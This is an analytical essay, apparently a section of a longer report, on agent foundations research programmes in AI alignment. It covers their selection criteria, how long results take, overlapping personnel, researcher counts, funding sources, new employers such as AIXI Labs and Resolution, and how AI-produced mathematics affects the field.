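The programmes also select for different qualities. In 2024, Dovetail would probably have rejected a gifted mathematician with no curiosity about agents. Iliad, which selects by "estimated mathematical strength", would probably have admitted the same person, and AFFINE might have rejected them for not caring enough about human extinction. Nobody has yet compared what the people admitted under these criteria went on to do, so it is not yet known which criteria work best.

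### What counts as success

Dovetail aims to produce theorems, though its leaders warn that a term is usually too short for one. Iliad was more confident when it launched its Fellowship, promising in *Announcing* that three months would give fellows "adequate time to generate substantial research outputs". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought that just learning to approach the problem probably takes several years. AFFINE therefore counted other outcomes as success: people who understand the problem, can explain it to governments, or can start sensible organisations once money is plentiful.

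These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of research. Iliad recruits people at doctoral level, and many of its projects are in learning theory or computational mechanics, where the methods already exist. Benson-Tilsen's estimate was about the hardest questions. A fellow who applies a known technique to a new network can fairly claim a substantial output in three months and still be years away from what Benson-Tilsen would call progress.

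Even within Dovetail, people disagreed about what to publish. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C chose dialogues as the main way to publish progress during the first fellowship, because conversations reveal where an explanation has skipped a step. The project was about ontology identification, roughly the task of finding the concepts a system uses and matching them to ours. Journals would not count such a dialogue as a result, but it might save later researchers some confusion.

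Some donors don't expect results soon. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains that its author gave PIBBSS $25,000 because the programme mainly supports basic research. The donor accepted that some of this work would probably come to nothing, but thought it could prove essential if alignment turns out to be very hard. This is reasonable, but it means a lack of early results can't show whether a programme is good or bad.

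In a comment on AFFINE's proposal, Sandy Tanwisuth, who has worked with several AI safety organisations, wrote that pressure to produce measurable results had hurt Tanwisuth's own research, and wanted a separate track for exploratory work. Lucius Bushnaq commented on often getting the impression that MATS graduates have not really heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. An organiser could cheaply run a better test than counting papers by asking participants to write out that case before and after a programme and having a stranger mark both versions without knowing which was which.

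### How long a result takes

A few dated examples give a rough idea of how long theorems in agent foundations take:

| Result | Starting point | Published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | MIRI makes the field its main focus, 2013 | 2016 | About 3 years |
| When updateless agents won't modify themselves | Demski leaves MIRI and plans to continue this work, June 2024 | 2025 | About a year |
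| General agents contain world models | Richens and Everitt's theorem on causal models, 2024 | June 2025 | About a year |
| The same for randomising agents and partial views | The June 2025 theorem | February 2026 | 8 months, about 3 of them in a fellowship |
| How much a best policy reveals | Altair's sample project, September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 months |

The starting points are rough, since nobody records when an idea begins, and some of the work was part-time. The table also leaves out projects that never reached a theorem, so the typical time must be longer than these five suggest. Most of these researchers had years of relevant experience before they started, which a new fellow lacks.

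Much of the research time goes into finding assumptions that don't already contain the answer. The 2024 theorem assumes an agent that keeps performing well however someone alters its environment. Richens and colleagues mention that this comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The 2025 theorem needed a different assumption, success at a wide range of goals. The question of whether an agent needs a model of its environment goes back at least to Conant and Ashby in 1970.

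The paper by Harwood and colleagues took 17 months, although its central idea is simple to state. In a world with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues proved that, if an observer has no idea what the actions do, each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

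To see why, take a world in which one policy is best, and compare that policy with a second one. Wherever the two choose different actions, swap the effects of those actions. The second policy now has exactly the effects that the first one had, so it is the best policy in the new world. This swap pairs each world where the first policy is best with one where the second is best, so the two sets of worlds are equally large. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is best narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information. For example, three states and two actions give eight policies, and therefore three bits.

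That argument fits in two paragraphs, but it works only if policies almost never tie for best. Most of the paper is a proof of this for three ways of adding up rewards over time. The question also changed during the work, from how far a controller can reduce entropy to what a policy reveals about the laws of its environment. Someone had to find the second question before anyone could prove the answer, and a ten-week plan has no obvious place for finding a new question.

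A fellow can produce a result in three months if the problem is fully stated at the start, as it was for Cifuentes. No newcomer in these programmes is known to have gone from a vague question to a theorem in that time. A programme with a fixed budget would probably get more theorems by keeping a few fellows for a year than by running four cohorts of newcomers, each of which spends about six weeks learning the background. Short cohorts are better for finding out who is worth keeping, which is how Dovetail planned to use them in 2025, when it still had money for extensions.

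### People who appear in several programmes

Some of the same people recur as organisers, mentors and grant recipients. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is executive director of Iliad, which runs ILIAD, the Intensive and the Fellowship and scheduled the 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon. *Announcing ILIAD* lists Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet as speakers, and ARIA lists both, along with Dovetail, among the 15 recipients of its seed grants for Mathematics for Safe AI. Kosoy also mentored at AFFINE. Abram Demski wrote a paper for ILIAD, credited the Carnegie Mellon conference with helping it, and spoke at AFFINE.

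Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and co-announced the first ILIAD, has the widest set of roles. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann helped run the £59 million programme as Technical Specialist from before it began and has now succeeded David Dalrymple (davidad) as its director.

There is little evidence that the conferences were a route to the grants. ARIA's Programme Directors award the seeds, and its January 2025 call named Dalrymple as the director responsible for the research area. Shortlisted applicants were to meet the Programme Director. The call doesn't mention Ammann, and it excluded ideas that belonged in Safeguarded AI, where Ammann worked. It also listed potential conflicts of interest among the things applicants might need to disclose. Ammann knew some of the people who received seeds, but there is no sign that Ammann helped choose them.

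The role of personal ties is easier to see at AFFINE. The organisers wrote that their funding page was partly meant to collect opinions from relevant people for a possible donor they were talking to. About ten people endorsed the project, and six of them mentioned knowing or having worked with an organiser. One of the six also noted a possible conflict of interest, because they might apply to take part.

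References like these are useful evidence. Benson-Tilsen had mentored the lead organiser, Mateusz Bagiński, and could judge whether he understood alignment. Kaarel Hänni expected the fellowship to be the best of its kind but was unsure whether the organisers would run it competently, because Hänni didn't know them well. Linda Linsefors knew two of the organisers and still publicly objected to their plan for fixed groups. But people who learned the subject from each other are likely to share the same blind spots, so their comments don't give a donor fully independent opinions.

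The overlap also affects how freely researchers can disagree. The LTFF, ARIA and AFFINE's private donor fund programmes separately, so no single grant-maker decides which ones continue. Meeting places are more concentrated, and someone who fell out with Iliad could lose access to both conference series, the course, the fellowship and the proceedings. The new journal, which Iliad is also helping to set up, would be less affected by such disputes if its editors recruit reviewers from outside this circle.

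Personal ties have helped the work survive so far. When MIRI closed its team, Demski could carry on through conferences and seminars that acquaintances were organising. But several programmes could fail at the same time because they share sources of money. Three of the five cases would stop if Iliad ran out of money, and Dovetail, Kosoy and Murfet's group have all depended on one ARIA scheme.

Having a sympathetic person inside a funder doesn't guarantee support either. In 2026 ARIA narrowed Safeguarded AI to cybersecurity and tools for proving software correct, because frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. Ammann's projects for trainees, listed in MATS's *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, include work on society's resilience to shocks from AI, which is far from embedded agency. ARIA still takes seed proposals on a rolling basis, and one of its criteria in 2025 was whether promising first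 results would lead it to provide more money. Dovetail, whose last funded fellows had to finish by mid-August 2026, could apply again with two papers to show.

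## Whether agent foundations has grown since 2023

More people learn about agent foundations each year through courses and conferences, but fewer seem to have had jobs in the field in 2025 than in 2023, even though AI safety as a whole grew quickly over that period. In 2026 the field gained a new employer and some public funding, but most of the new jobs in theoretical alignment require more experience than a fellowship provides.

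### Counting the researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100 respectively. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn entries and published work before making an "intuitive guess" at its size. The best-fitting curve for the technical figures rises 21 per cent a year, which implies roughly 400 people in 2023.

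McAleese put four organisations in the category of agent foundations:

| Organisation | Full-time equivalents | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 | Closed its technical research in 2024 |
| Dovetail | 5 | Active |
| CORAL, Kosoy's group | 2 | Active |
| Orthogonal | 1 | Active |

That makes 18 people with MIRI and 8 without it. McAleese's model applies each organisation's latest staff numbers to all earlier years, but Altair was the only person at Dovetail in 2023, so 14 is a better figure for that year. On these numbers, agent foundations fell from about 3.5 per cent of technical AI safety in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

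The field lost posts, but it probably lost fewer people. Demski and other former MIRI researchers who continued independently stayed in the field, but they dropped out of the count because they belong to no organisation on the list. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with revision, and inferred that the true current figures might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Doubling the eight gives only 16, and a fair comparison would have to raise the 2023 figure too.

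Surveys of research agendas are not much more help. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimates that two people work on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates three. For natural abstractions, the programme that includes natural latents, the estimate went from "2?" to "1-10", a range too wide to show whether the number changed. The 2025 edition has no estimate for agent foundations itself but names eight people, five of whom are Dovetail's two leaders and the rest of its first cohort. Adding the names under tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda brings the total to 15. The lists are incomplete, since they leave out Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the ten outputs under agent foundations. Altair wrote two more, so the two of them account for at least six of the ten.

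Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Adding the three-person core team of AIXI Labs, which Wyeth founded, to McAleese's count of eight gives 11, or six if Dovetail's five posts ended with its grant in August. Technical AI safety would have reached about 730 people in 2026 if it had kept growing at the same rate. Agent foundations probably has fewer paid posts than it had before MIRI's withdrawal, and it has almost certainly shrunk relative to the rest of technical AI safety.

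### The programmes' share of the money

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, judging by its public grants. The sums behind the new programmes are tiny by comparison (pounds converted at $1.33):

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2025 | About $400 million |
| First round of the UK's Alignment Project | £27 million, or about $36 million |
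| Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants, 2025 | About $35 million |
| LTFF's grants, 2025 | About $3 million |
| Dovetail's ARIA grant, at the likeliest figure | £299,760, or about $400,000 |
| Allowances for Iliad's first three Intensives | About $340,000 |
| AFFINE's seminar budget | $179,520 |

Dovetail's grant, Iliad's allowances and AFFINE's budget total about $920,000, or 0.2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent. Iliad's payroll is the largest item missing from that sum. If each of its 15 to 20 staff costs $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total with payroll is still below 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's spending.

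Coefficient Giving's total covers governance, evaluations and training as well as research, so a comparison with it understates the size of theory relative to similar work. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Dovetail's grant is about 3 per cent of that, a respectable share for such a small group.

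Small theoretical groups may also be badly placed to benefit from the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's AI safety total may reach $1 billion in 2026, but it usually finds its grantees itself, and its 226 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Someone in Altair's position in 2024 would not have been an obvious recipient. The LTFF, which gave Altair his first $60,000, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is reorganising and has warned that its grants may come late.

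### The Alignment Project

The largest new source of public money for theory is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Governments, companies and philanthropists later raised this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

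The Alignment Project says its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is about £450,000, which is 50% larger than the grant that probably paid for Dovetail.

UK AISI did not list agent foundations among the subjects on which it sought proposals. The list, reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, runs from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. An agent foundations researcher could fit a proposal under several of these headings, and the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* also invited proposals on problems outside the list.

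Six of the funded projects are well enough described to classify:

| Recipients | Project | Subject | Agent foundations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI that proposes and checks hypotheses and has as little agency as possible | AI design | No |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Economics | No, but it borders on it |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Theory of deep learning | No |
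| Ben Van Roy | A general model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Mathematical theory of learning agents | Borderline |
| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | The data that agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics | No |
| AIXI Labs | Safety of variants of AIXI | Theory of ideal agents | Yes |

(Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the projects of Van Roy and Duchi. Amii (2026) reports two more grants, for work on making AI systems more trustworthy and secure, which are unlikely to be agent foundations.)

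One of these grants is clearly for agent foundations, and Van Roy's would count under a generous definition. A third may have gone to Kosoy's agenda, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists UK AISI among its funders, though that money may have come from another scheme. Three grants would be 5 per cent of the 60, several times the field's share of researchers, and the other 50 or so projects may include more. The programme mainly supports theoretical alignment, through economists, statisticians and learning theorists who already have university posts.

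The funding may not last. UK AISI said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but the Alignment Project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. Part of the reason may be that several people who ran the first round have since left UK AISI to start their own organisation.

### New employers

AIXI Labs is the new employer closest to agent foundations. Its core team is Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. They want to prove results about cautious variants of Hutter's ideal agent, and then apply the safety methods to agents built on language models. For example, an agent that learns by trial and error may fall into a trap it can't recover from. Most of the standard theory assumes there are no such traps, but AIXI's environments can contain them, so the model is well suited to studying how an agent should behave near one.

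One critic objects that AIXI solves the wrong problem because it treats reward as the thing to maximise, while engineers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want. Engineers choose short tasks and protected reward channels to keep the signal reliable. A theory in which the agent ignores what the signal was for may describe systems that nobody would have a reason to build. Wyeth and colleagues think that learning agents with long horizons will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but they accept that they need to make this claim more rigorous. Much of their theorems' value for safety depends on this claim.

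The jobs are well paid but few. AIXI Labs, a new employer in the field, offers research scientists £120,000 to £160,000 a year, about two to two and a half times Dovetail's 2026 rate, but these posts are for machine learning researchers. For people at an earlier stage, AIXI Labs runs quarterly fellowships, with a stipend of about £5,000 to £10,000 according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. It is moving partly away from agent foundations, and plans to make the next round of fellowships more empirical. Wyeth has also been shifting from curiosity-driven agent foundations to work more directly about safety, because Wyeth now thinks that superintelligence may arrive quite soon.

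The other large addition is Sequent, the nonprofit that Timaeus formed in June with researchers from UK AISI. It changed its name to Resolution within weeks, after its founders found a formal verification startup called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It plans to pursue many theoretical and empirical approaches at once, hoping that at least one succeeds.

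Theoretical alignment has not had funding on this scale before. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will get $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. The base grant is 67 times what AFFINE sought for its seminar and a year of open-ended research. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

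Resolution lists agent foundations among its interests, as one of three topics under game theory. Its founders expect that some of the field's deep ideas could improve methods for supervising existing language models, though agent foundations researchers usually have more distant goals. The final choice of subjects will depend on which research directors join. A director from agent foundations could build a larger team than MIRI ever had for the subject, but if none joins, Resolution may do almost nothing in it.

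Most of the recent trainees could not apply for these jobs, because Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit they may make things worse for these trainees by hiring experienced researchers who might otherwise have started other organisations. They have asked for ideas about postdoctoral-style posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas. The grant also includes a small budget for funding other groups.

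Such plans can be fragile. Orthogonal, an earlier employer, began in 2023 as a European nonprofit for agent foundations, and its founders meant to hire researchers in the field if they could afford to. The 2023 survey of agendas lists about three people and at least $438,000 for Orthogonal's main project. By 2025, McAleese counted one person.

### Where the alumni went

Dovetail's first cohort is the easiest to follow. Harwood became the group's co-leader, Faustino shared credit for its paper on optimal policies, and the 2025 survey lists Daniel C and Ku among the people active in agent foundations. All four were still connected with the subject about a year after they started. That retention is high, but it shows only that Altair chose committed people and kept working with them. None of the four is known to have moved to a lasting research post outside Dovetail.

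There is little evidence about the later groups, because Dovetail, Iliad and AFFINE appear not to have published lists of where their participants went, and most participants finished only in 2026. In the known cases, people who stayed in the field often went on to train others, such as Harwood at Dovetail, Bagiński at AFFINE and the Iliad fellows who taught on Iliad's course. One would expect this when there are more course places than research jobs.

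The ILIAD conferences have stronger links to employers. Jesse Hoogland, who led the 2024 track on singular learning theory, and Daniel Murfet, who spoke that year, are both founders of Resolution. But both were established researchers before they came, so the founding of Resolution owes little to the conferences, and their subject was never agent foundations.

Competition for posts is likely to be severe. If each of Iliad's last three courses of 2026 is as large as one of its earlier ones, it will have taught about 110 to 180 people this year. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships of all kinds in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese found working in the whole field in 2025. Many strong mathematicians will probably go into interpretability or return to academic careers, which may be good for AI safety but will not enlarge agent foundations.

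### What AI mathematicians change

AI systems began producing important new mathematics in 2026. When Resolution launched, its founders cited AI's help in disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled much more famous problems, so a theoretical programme can no longer assume that proofs will be the slow part of its work.

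Geoffrey Irving, Murfet and their co-founders conclude that theory has become more valuable, because an automated researcher produces many claims and it is hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. A proof provides a check that an experiment doesn't, and in their words "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also want to use experiments to check theory, because a faulty idea is less likely to survive two different kinds of test.

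Suppose that one in ten ideas from an automated system is sound, and that a test passes 90 per cent of sound ideas and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 90 sound ones and 180 unsound ones pass, so a third of the ideas that pass are sound. If a second test with the same error rates is then applied to those 270 ideas, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 81 sound ideas and 36 unsound ones pass, so 69 per cent are sound.

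Agent foundations can't take full advantage of this, because it mostly lacks the experiments. Proof checking also can't catch its most typical errors. A computer could verify every line of the good regulator theorem, even though the theorem's "model" may carry no information about the system. Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations* makes a related point, arguing that the subject is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians may prove theorems about whatever axioms they like, whereas Altair is trying to understand agents, which are real things, by almost purely mathematical methods. An AI that is excellent at proving theorems doesn't necessarily help with choosing what to formalise.

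Irving and his colleagues mostly agree with Altair on this. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that machines do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. AFFINE's organisers use the same premise to argue for training beginners to find the right questions. Resolution instead plans to bring together experts who already have this judgement and record how they use it, so that AI systems can learn it too. Under that plan human theorists remain essential, but relatively few are needed, and perhaps only for a while. Irving and his co-founders note that anyone who believes in artificial general intelligence must believe that machines can acquire this judgement.

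The results from Dovetail's fellowship suggest that training in proofs has lost the most value. Cifuentes's extension of a theorem that somebody else had formalised was a sensible three-month project in late 2025, but AI is now best at this kind of task. AI might also have greatly shortened the work on the long proof by Harwood and colleagues, but it would have helped much less with finding their question. A ten-week fellowship could therefore get further than it used to if its fellows let AI do the proofs and spent their time on definitions.

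It is unclear whether people can learn to choose definitions that way. Irving and his co-founders think that researchers acquire judgement through long experience and close mentoring, and proving modest theorems has always been a large part of that experience. Fellows who skip that work may get results sooner but understand them less. If newcomers need several years, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, someone who began in 2026 will be ready only around 2030, when machines may have the same judgement.
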